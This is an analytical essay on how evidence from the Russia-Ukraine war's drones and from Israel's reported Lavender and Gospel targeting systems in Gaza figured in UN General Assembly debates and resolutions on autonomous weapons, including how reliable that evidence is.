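# Ukraine and Gaza as evidence in the UN General Assembly's debates on autonomous weapons

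## How the General Assembly came to debate autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, at first almost entirely in Geneva. The UN General Assembly in New York, where all 193 member states sit, took up the subject in 2023 and has voted on a resolution about it every year since. During those debates, drones with some autonomy spread along the front in Russia's war against Ukraine, and journalists reported that Israel used AI systems to generate targets in Gaza. Diplomats, UN officials and campaigners have cited both wars as evidence that new law is urgently needed. How well either war supports that argument depends largely on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

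### New York and Geneva

The Assembly does its disarmament work in the First Committee, where every member state has a seat. Delegates give speeches there each October and vote on draft resolutions a few weeks later. The full Assembly then votes again, usually in December. As Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the committee approved the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons on 5 November and the Assembly adopted it on 2 December.

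Such a resolution is a recommendation and does not oblige any state, even one that voted for it, to stop building or using a weapon. But the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, call a meeting, or put the subject on next year's agenda. It can also open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, though the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

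The Geneva talks, by contrast, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). The parties left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

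Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, wrote that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly exploited the consensus rule to block proposals for negotiations. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, describe this happening at a session in August 2024. Many delegations wanted binding restrictions, but India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others opposed language they found too restrictive. The group agreed on very little, and many delegations began to talk about taking the matter to the General Assembly.

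States that benefit from a veto are not the only ones that defend consensus. Several governments value the Geneva group because it includes the countries with the most advanced weapons, and they fear that a second set of talks would split the effort. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) found that 27 of 58 replies from states and intergovernmental bodies named the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. Most of the states voting for the Assembly's resolutions still wanted the Geneva talks to succeed first, which helps explain why the resolutions call for less than their sponsors do in speeches. In November 2026, states in the Geneva talks pledged to continue them, with the question of binding rules still open, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

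### Selecting and attacking

The definition depends on whether a person selects or attacks the target after the weapon is activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, uses a working definition of this kind. Some governments drew on it when they sent their views to the Secretary-General for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report diplomats cite as A/79/88.

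A remotely piloted drone performs neither function by itself. A pilot watches the video feed, picks the target and carries out the attack. The drone may be cheap, numerous and deadly without being autonomous. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. It can do much of the selecting, but it does not attack. Terminal guidance is harder to classify because onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch and finishes the attack, but an operator has usually chosen the target.

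Several states told the Secretary-General in 2024 that "nominal human input" was not sufficient, meaning actions with no material effect on how a system selects or engages its targets. On that view, a person who confirms whatever the machine proposes does not control it. Many states and campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, in which a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force. However, one view in the Secretary-General's report was that a single standard of control would be inappropriate for systems so different from one another.

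States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons during the Assembly's first three years of resolutions on them. Bruun and colleagues describe two disputes from the Geneva sessions of 2025. The first was over the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the term used in UN titles. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word. Most other states wanted to drop it because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and because the word might leave a loophole for systems that only injure people or destroy property.

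In the second dispute, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Without "identify", they warned, the talks would spread to weapons outside the group's mandate, such as guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the category too narrow. A drone with terminal guidance closely resembles a guided missile, so the choice of verbs affects how many of the weapons flying over Ukraine the definition covers. Some governments would also leave out certain air-defence systems, which armies have used for decades without legal controversy. Bruun and colleagues think much of this disagreement stems from states' vested interests in a broad or a narrow category.

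On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The negotiators had not yet made the text public at the time of the report. The text is a step towards talks on a possible treaty, but it is not legally binding. The old disagreements will probably return once a definition carries legal consequences.

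### From a joint statement to three resolutions

The Assembly's involvement grew out of a joint statement by 70 states in the First Committee in October 2022. In July 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, which called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). Much of the record of these debates comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a treaty.

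On 5 October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal. They asked political leaders to negotiate a new legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026. The date is worth noticing. Hamas attacked Israel two days later, and the war in Gaza followed, so events in that war cannot have prompted the appeal or the deadline in it. Ukraine is another matter, since Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, before even the 70-state statement. But the Geneva talks are older than that invasion as well. Both wars entered an argument that was already under way. (Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.)

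Austria and 43 co-sponsors brought the first draft resolution to the First Committee that autumn, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023. In it the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address concerns about autonomous weapons, gave the subject its own agenda item and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report back. This resolution and its two successors each passed with more than 150 states in favour.

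In resolution 79/62, of 2 December 2024, the General Assembly went further and called two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 to consider the Secretary-General's report. The sponsors worded the resolution carefully with regard to the expert group in Geneva, specifying that the talks would proceed "in full complementarity with" the group and support its mandate. The consultations were open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, and civil society, including scientists and industry.

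Ninety-six states took part in the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and Spoljaric opened them with video messages, and the chair of the Geneva group gave a briefing. The programme listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, began with an introduction to the report and then covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations in turn, with expert briefings and discussion. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* welcomed the time given to human rights law and international criminal law, which had received less attention in Geneva. Many delegates also discussed police use and armed groups acquiring the technology. The participants had no mandate to negotiate, and no negotiations took place.

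The First Committee approved the third resolution, 80/57, on 6 November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. In the draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2025), the Assembly calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encourages further exchanges among states but, unlike the year before, schedules none. The draft mentions a possible arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and also acknowledges that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances. It refers to the danger of "exacerbating existing conflicts" without naming one, and does not mention Ukraine or Gaza anywhere else.

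### The Secretary-General's report of 2024

UNODA wrote to governments on 1 February 2024, and the report reproduces the replies that arrived by 25 May, when both wars were in progress. The report is dated 1 July and was published on 6 August. Klare and Liang write that 73 states and 33 civil society organisations contributed. Stop Killer Robots counted 49 replies from individual states, and the difference is most likely due to joint submissions, such as a communiqué by 22 Ibero-American countries. Russia, Israel and the State of Palestine each replied, but the annex contains no reply from Ukraine.

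The summary and conclusions fill about fifteen of the document's 179 pages. The summary starts with definitions and human control, then covers humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns. The main legal concern was compliance with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The summary then lists possible military benefits, including greater precision, less risk to soldiers and fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The last part covers forums and next steps. Many states supported a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that no one can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Several others considered existing law sufficient.

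UN officials deliberately wrote the summary in neutral language. It attributes opinions to "several States" or uses phrases such as "the view was expressed", without naming the governments. The annex shows which government argued what. Austria, for instance, wanted a treaty, while Australia found no express requirement of human control in international humanitarian law and wanted states to agree first on how existing law applies. The same neutrality limits what the summary reveals about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It names neither, and its closest reference to them is a remark that artificial intelligence was already in use on the battlefield.

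Guterres was less reserved in his own conclusions, calling machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and saying that international law should ban them. He repeated his 2026 deadline for a treaty that would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. He urged the CCW parties to fulfil their mandate quickly, encouraged the Assembly to stay involved and suggested the informal consultations that states then agreed to hold. His reading of the replies was that there was a "strong sense that time is running out". Stop Killer Robots counted 35 of the 58 replies as clearly supporting the negotiation of a binding instrument, but Klare and Liang point out that the undecided and opposed states included China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United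 Kingdom and the United States.

### What the records can show

A delegate's reference to Gaza or Ukraine shows that the delegation found the example useful, but it is poor evidence of what happened on the battlefield. It also does not show, on its own, that the war changed the government's position. A state that asked for a treaty in 2022 and mentioned Gaza in 2024 may have found a better illustration for a position it already held.

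The UN publishes verbatim records of formal meetings of the First Committee and the full Assembly. These contain the edited text of every speech, translated where necessary, and are the best evidence of who said what and when. The UN library's catalogue is less reliable. Its entry for resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia among the additional sponsors, although China abstained on the resolution and Russia voted against it. The list refers to a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly voted, so it probably belongs to another text.

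Informal meetings, such as the consultations of May 2025, have no verbatim record. Although 96 states took part in those consultations, UNODA posted written statements from only seven national delegations, one of which spoke for a group. For the others, the sources are the recordings and automatic transcripts of them. A transcript is useful for finding out that a delegate raised Gaza, but it is unreliable for exact quotation because speech-recognition software garbles names and numbers and sometimes drops a "not", and because the English may be the interpreter's rather than the delegate's.

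Written submissions, such as those in the annex to A/79/88, have usually passed through several ministries, so they show a government's considered position better than a remark made in debate. But a reply written in May 2024 cannot cover later events in either war.

An explanation of vote is a short statement of a state's reasons for voting as it did. It provides the closest link between an argument and a vote, but it is voluntary, and governments choose which reasons to make public. Delegations can also use a right of reply to answer what others have said about them. Accused states often use these replies to put their own account on the record, which makes the replies relevant to both wars.

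## Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war as evidence

Human pilots fly most of the drones over Ukraine by radio or fibre-optic cable, choose the targets and steer the drones into them, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. Since 2023 both armies have added software that takes over steering in the last part of the attack, and since 2025 reports of very uneven quality have described drones that also select the target. A General Assembly delegate who cites Ukraine may mean any of these. Only the drones that select their own targets clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the public evidence about them is the weakest.

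### Terminal guidance

Armies adopted terminal guidance mainly to counter jamming. The typical attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Jammers block the radio link with noise, often just short of the target, because soldiers place portable jammers around anything valuable. Hills and buildings can also break the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian operators said that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Even very skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent.

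The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) gives a reporter's eyewitness account of a test of Underdog, a guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot flew by hand until a car appeared on his screen, put a square cursor over it and selected a function called pixel lock. Then he lifted his hands from the controller. The software kept the car in view and steered the drone into a dive at it, and the driver could not escape by turning. The attack would have continued even if a jammer had cut the link. The link held, so the pilot could take back control at the last moment and spare the car. The test took place in easy conditions, in daylight with a slow-moving car and no other traffic.

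Near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, jamming stopped two ordinary quadcopters that a Ukrainian pilot had sent against a suspected Russian drone team in some warehouses. A second crew then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and his navigator compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers.

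CSIS estimated that the software raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These numbers deserve some caution because they rest on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers and imply a bigger gain than the "three to four times" given in the same study. A hit also only means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is less optimistic. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS had given an average of one kilometre in combat. These accounts cover different products and come from people with different incentives.

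Russia's first drone with this kind of machine vision was the Lancet-3, which its forces began using in the second half of 2023. Combat footage from the following winter showed one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving into a pile of debris at the last moment. This kind of failure matters for the legal debate even though the drone did not select its target, because an operator can choose a lawful target, lose the link, and be unable to intervene when the software steers the drone towards something else.

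### Drones that may select their own targets

On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed six Russian drones operating as a group, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. The drones navigated by recognising the terrain visually, and they reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the strike.

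The description closely matches the V2U, a Russian drone that Bondar (2026) examined for CSIS in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat, whereas CSIS had written only a year earlier that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Ukrainian technicians had found no components for operator control in intercepted V2Us, but did find enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones also flew through jammed areas, appeared to select targets independently and coordinated by visual markings. "Likely" still seems the right word, because although the missing radio equipment means that nobody was steering, someone watching an attack cannot easily tell whether the drone found a vehicle by itself or flew to a point that a soldier had programmed.

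The New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. This contradicts Bondar less than it seems to, because a weapon can be autonomous in the sense that matters at the UN without planning its own mission. If soldiers launch a drone towards a village and it attacks the first lorry it recognises, it has selected and attacked a target after activation, even though people did everything else. The same article said that X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, had trained software to find a stationary object such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot.

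On the Ukrainian side the claims mostly come from people who build or promote the weapons:

- In May 2025 a start-up announced the first autonomous missions of GOGOL-M, a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that a new Ukrainian mothership with the same range could find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered the real autonomy of such systems unclear.
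- In June 2026 a report appeared that ten Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, after switching to a "Terminator mode" and cutting their communications. As Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out, the claim originates with one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.
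- In July 2026 Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Nobody was mass-producing it yet.

Fedorov's statement about Crimea is the best of these, because he had run the ministry and was describing something that Ukraine does not officially do. But he is also enthusiastic about such weapons, said he might join a company developing one, and gave few details that an outsider could check.

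### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed case dates from 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a small drone resembling a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that operators had programmed it to fly to this particular station. Once close, it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. (Her report in April had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded.)

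The hardware is the strongest part of the evidence. Journalists photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside two unexploded Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile that August. The module makes onboard targeting possible, but its presence does not prove that it happened. It is a commercial product that costs a few hundred dollars, and a drone can use one simply to navigate by landmarks.

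The drones also had no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the fatal one flew in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted radio signals. This is fairly convincing evidence against a remote pilot, but the drones could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, as some earlier models in the war did.

The software would distinguish the two. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images and read code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. For now, the public has only the Ukrainian side's word for this crucial evidence. Meduza also observed that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, but its parts are consistent with each other and with the earlier findings about the V2U,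 and it would be surprising if none of these drones selected targets.

### Applying the definition

With Underdog, the pilot selects the target by putting the cursor on a particular car, then approves the attack, and the software only carries it out. If the definition requires a weapon to both select and attack targets after activation, a drone with pixel lock falls outside it.

In their 2024 replies to the United Nations, states listed forms of control that people should retain, including the ability to exercise legal judgement, to limit the types of target and the area of use, and to interrupt or deactivate the system. Underdog's pilot has most of these until the link breaks, and then can no longer interrupt or deactivate the drone. A soldier who has fired an artillery shell cannot stop it either, but a shell, unlike the drone, does not follow a target.

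If the Ukrainian account is right, the Molniya falls within the definition, because nobody could intervene after launch and the software picked one object out of a category. The operators kept some control by setting the area and the type of target, but they could not see who was standing at the petrol station at the moment of attack.

A government that wanted a narrow definition could reply that the operators chose the target, the station, and that the software chose only the point of impact, much as a guided missile might. That reading is somewhat plausible when the search area is a single forecourt, but it gets harder to defend as the area grows. A drone that searches several kilometres of road for anything resembling a lorry has clearly selected its own target.

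Another difficulty with using Zaporizhzhia as the example of what autonomy does to civilians is that the people who programmed the flight chose to attack the station. Local air-defence officials said Russia had been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment centres. If the station had no military use, attacking it was unlawful with any weapon. The software's own contribution to the deaths seems to have been failing to steer around a building.

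### From "drones are everywhere" to "autonomous weapons are in use"

The war made drones in general very visible. Fedorov said they caused about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. But The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share has since grown, almost entirely in terminal guidance. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025.

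CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A Ukrainian announcement about autonomous drones may therefore describe drones that a soldier steers remotely. Anyone who repeated it in the General Assembly, where "autonomous" has a narrower meaning, would then be making a false claim without realizing it.

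Some specialists also claim more than the public evidence supports. In the 2026 opinion piece *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote that the use of autonomous weapons in this war was "bringing daily battlefield casualties" and that they were now "a battlefield reality". Blanchard defines these weapons as ones that identify and attack targets without human intervention, but names no system or strike. Calling them a battlefield reality is reasonable in light of the V2U. The claim of daily casualties would be easy to support for drones with terminal guidance, but the public evidence does not support it for drones that select their own targets. Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots was more careful when he spoke to The New York Times about the Ukrainian drones. He said that increasing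 autonomy raised serious questions, and placed the moral line at the capacity to select targets autonomously.

Some of the worst drone attacks on civilians in this war have little to do with autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes quadcopter attacks in Kherson that left residents afraid both to go outside and to stay at home, and that helped to empty the city. It blames a warring party that wanted to target civilians. A rule requiring meaningful human control would not stop a pilot who sees a civilian on his screen and attacks anyway. Existing law already forbids such attacks, so Kherson is an argument for enforcement and accountability. A speaker who cites it in support of a treaty on autonomous weapons needs a further argument, for example that autonomy would let an army carry out the same attacks with fewer pilots.

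The claim that autonomous weapons were already in use in Ukraine was mostly a prediction in 2023 and 2024, and became a defensible description during 2025. When the First Committee took up its first resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023, the Lancet-3 had only just appeared with machine vision. A year later the public evidence still consisted mainly of terminal guidance and developers' claims, and the supposed test at Chasiv Yar was unknown. The informal consultations in New York ended on 13 May 2025, five days before the Russian swarm was sighted. By the vote that November, a delegate could have cited the swarm and a V2U that, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia came after all three resolutions.

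### Ukraine's argument from self-defence

Ukraine is under attack and is also one of the places where these weapons are developing fastest. Small Wars Journal describes its official position as one of restraint, saying that Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement and has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. The same article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that its government funds and buys terminal guidance. Fedorov's account of the Crimea tests also seems to conflict with the official position, unless testing a weapon in real strikes does not count as fielding it.

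The first argument for autonomy is that Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central goal was to replace people on the front line with machines. Drone pilots are also prime targets. In a July 2025 interview with RBC-Ukraine, *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov discussed autonomy as a response to Rubicon, a Russian unit that reportedly hunts Ukrainian operators. By the following spring he had gone much further, telling Kramer (2026) in *Enter the killer robots* that autonomous weapons "are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected.

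Protecting pilots does not by itself require a drone to select targets. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that he wanted operators to be able to control battlefield drones from any Ukrainian city, which would move them out of danger and still leave the choice of target to them. Jamming is a better reason for autonomy, because a distant pilot depends on a link that the enemy can cut. But both armies found a simpler solution in controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, and terminal guidance solves much of the remaining problem by steering the drone after a person has chosen the target. Full autonomy adds the ability to attack where no link works and nobody knows in advance exactly what is there. This ability is militarily valuable, but using it in those conditions also poses the greatest risk to civilians.

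Fedorov considered the risks lower than critics think, and his aides said the technology mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. But at least one Ukrainian product, the ZIR module described by CSIS, can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, though recognising a civilian car may help a drone to avoid it. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should have to carry AI, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot identify what it is about to hit. That comparison is fair when a drone replaces a shell, but not when it replaces a pilot who has a camera. The Ukrainian officer responsible for new technology in the 13th Khartia Brigade and other technicians said that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

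International humanitarian law binds both defender and aggressor, so Ukraine must distinguish civilians from fighters even though it was attacked. But being under attack affects what Ukraine can reasonably accept in a treaty. A ban would bind only the states that joined, and Russia voted against even the Assembly's non-binding resolution in 2025. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, Ukraine would give up a weapon that Russia was already testing on Ukrainian cities.

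## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza as evidence

The reports from Gaza concern software that helped the Israeli military choose targets before anyone launched a weapon. Most of them come from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the left-leaning Israeli +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April 2024, described a system of the same name that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

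Both articles rely on anonymous sources. The first draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and the second on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and worked with AI-generated targets themselves.

### From data to strike

The Israeli military itself announced that it used the Gospel, saying on 2 November 2023 that the system produced targets at a fast pace. A senior intelligence official said that this allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

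Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November, or about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 140 a day in the 2021 war. In earlier wars the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks. The Gospel may explain why it did not run out this time, but the army may also have broadened what it counted as a target. About half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Several sources said the army attacks these mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, a practice that goes back to at least 2014.

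Lavender rated people in Gaza, including those Israeli intelligence had never investigated. The military already had mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its data scientists trained Lavender on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software then looked for the same features in other residents and rated each person from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

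Officers decided which rating made someone a potential target, and they changed the threshold over time. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had too few targets. The number of people marked "changed all the time", and the often-quoted figure of 37,000 was its peak.

If the target scored high enough and counted as a junior fighter, an officer checked only that the target was male, for example by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. An officer could then add the man to tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when he seemed to have entered his family's home. A targeting officer marked the house, and the air force bombed it if the expected civilian deaths were within the limit. Three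 of the officers said the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive bombs.

Two officers put that limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter during the first weeks. B. remembered it starting at 15, falling to five and rising again. They said the military on several occasions approved the deaths of more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander.

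The reported error rate of about 10 percent comes from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would not have belonged to Hamas's armed wing, but this is only a rough guide. Nobody outside the military knows how many of them Israel attacked. The error rate also probably rose when officers lowered the threshold, since B. said the software then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The check also measured whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether the bomb hit that person. According to B., the most common mistake was that a target had given his phone to a son, brother or someone else, and the military then bombed that person at home with his family.

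The officers' accounts also disagree about timing. The military reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the manual check. But one officer said that the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two, while another said that tracking expanded a few weeks later to everyone Lavender had marked. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, and the disagreement makes it hard to say how many were connected to Lavender. +972 Magazine attributes thousands of deaths to the program's decisions, which is plausible if the later dates are right, but it does not trace individual strikes to Lavender's scores.

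### Israel's denial and later evidence

The military denied much of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, without fixed categories, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender again on 7 April.

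The military's account is partly compatible with what the officers said. A directive can require an independent examination that officers then skip under pressure, and B. described superiors shouting at them for more targets. A database can also contain scores. The claim that the military has no system that predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because one of its commanders had described such a system the year before. In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, reported by Israeli media at the time, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 explained how a machine finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the military had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He also emphasised that people made the final decisions.

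Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the lecture and the book that September and concluded that the system in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. The technique, positive unlabeled learning, uses examples of people the military already suspects to search a large population, whose status is unknown, for people who resemble them. The software has no confirmed group of civilians for comparison, which makes it difficult to distinguish a fighter from, say, a fighter's cousin who calls the same people. Human Rights Watch thought that such a process relied largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a whole population.

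Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but did not confirm its technical details. It could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. It relied on press reports for its account of the cursory checks, so its analysis supports the description of the technology much better than the description of how officers used it.

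RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank, similarly cautioned that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems. The analyst had first thought that the Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but the reporting on Lavender challenged that view, and he concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Israel very likely has software that scores people in Gaza. The accounts of the 20-second check and the civilian limits are credible, since they come from several officers with direct experience, some of whom defended the practice, but they remain contested.

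### How the reports reached the General Assembly

On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender article appeared, António Guterres told journalists that he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel's bombing campaign used AI to identify targets, particularly in densely populated residential areas. He said that no part of a life-and-death decision affecting entire families should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms".

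That October, Stop Killer Robots told delegates in *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* that reports of Israel's "military AI tools" in Gaza had shown the devastating harm that comes from speeding up violence through automation. The campaign did not call these tools autonomous weapons. It mentioned investment in autonomous weapons as a separate development of the past year, then said that negotiating new law on such weapons was more urgent than ever. Listeners could easily have missed that the statement had moved from one technology to another.

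Neither Guterres nor Stop Killer Robots named Lavender or the Gospel, and their general wording was easier to defend. The Israeli military's own announcement about the Gospel supports the claim that Israel used AI to produce targets, but the claim that Lavender chose whom to kill depends on anonymous officers whose account Israel rejects. Ray Acheson, who edits a newsletter on the First Committee for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, was less cautious. In *Tech Won't Save Us*, Acheson (2025) wrote that wherever militaries had used AI in their operations, it had "aided genocide and war crimes", but did not name a system or a strike.

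Iran, Algeria, Indonesia and Pakistan did not mention AI in Gaza during a First Committee debate on 27 October 2025 that covered military AI and cybersecurity, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Iran condemned Israeli cyberattacks and the booby-trapped communication devices that exploded in Lebanon. Pakistan warned about autonomous loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Algeria and Indonesia asked for human control over military AI without using Gaza as an example. The four governments may have raised AI in Gaza at other meetings or through the groups that speak on their behalf, so the transcript does not show that states ignored the reports.

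Israel does not appear to have replied directly to the First Committee about Lavender or the Gospel. According to Acheson, a harsh critic of Israel, its delegation used rights of reply in late October 2025 to attack supporters of the Palestinians as haters of the truth. Acheson quotes nothing about AI from those replies. When the committee voted on the military AI resolution on 6 November, Israel explained its positions on two other resolutions from the same group, about development and cybersecurity, but not on the military AI resolution. The source for this is UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript.

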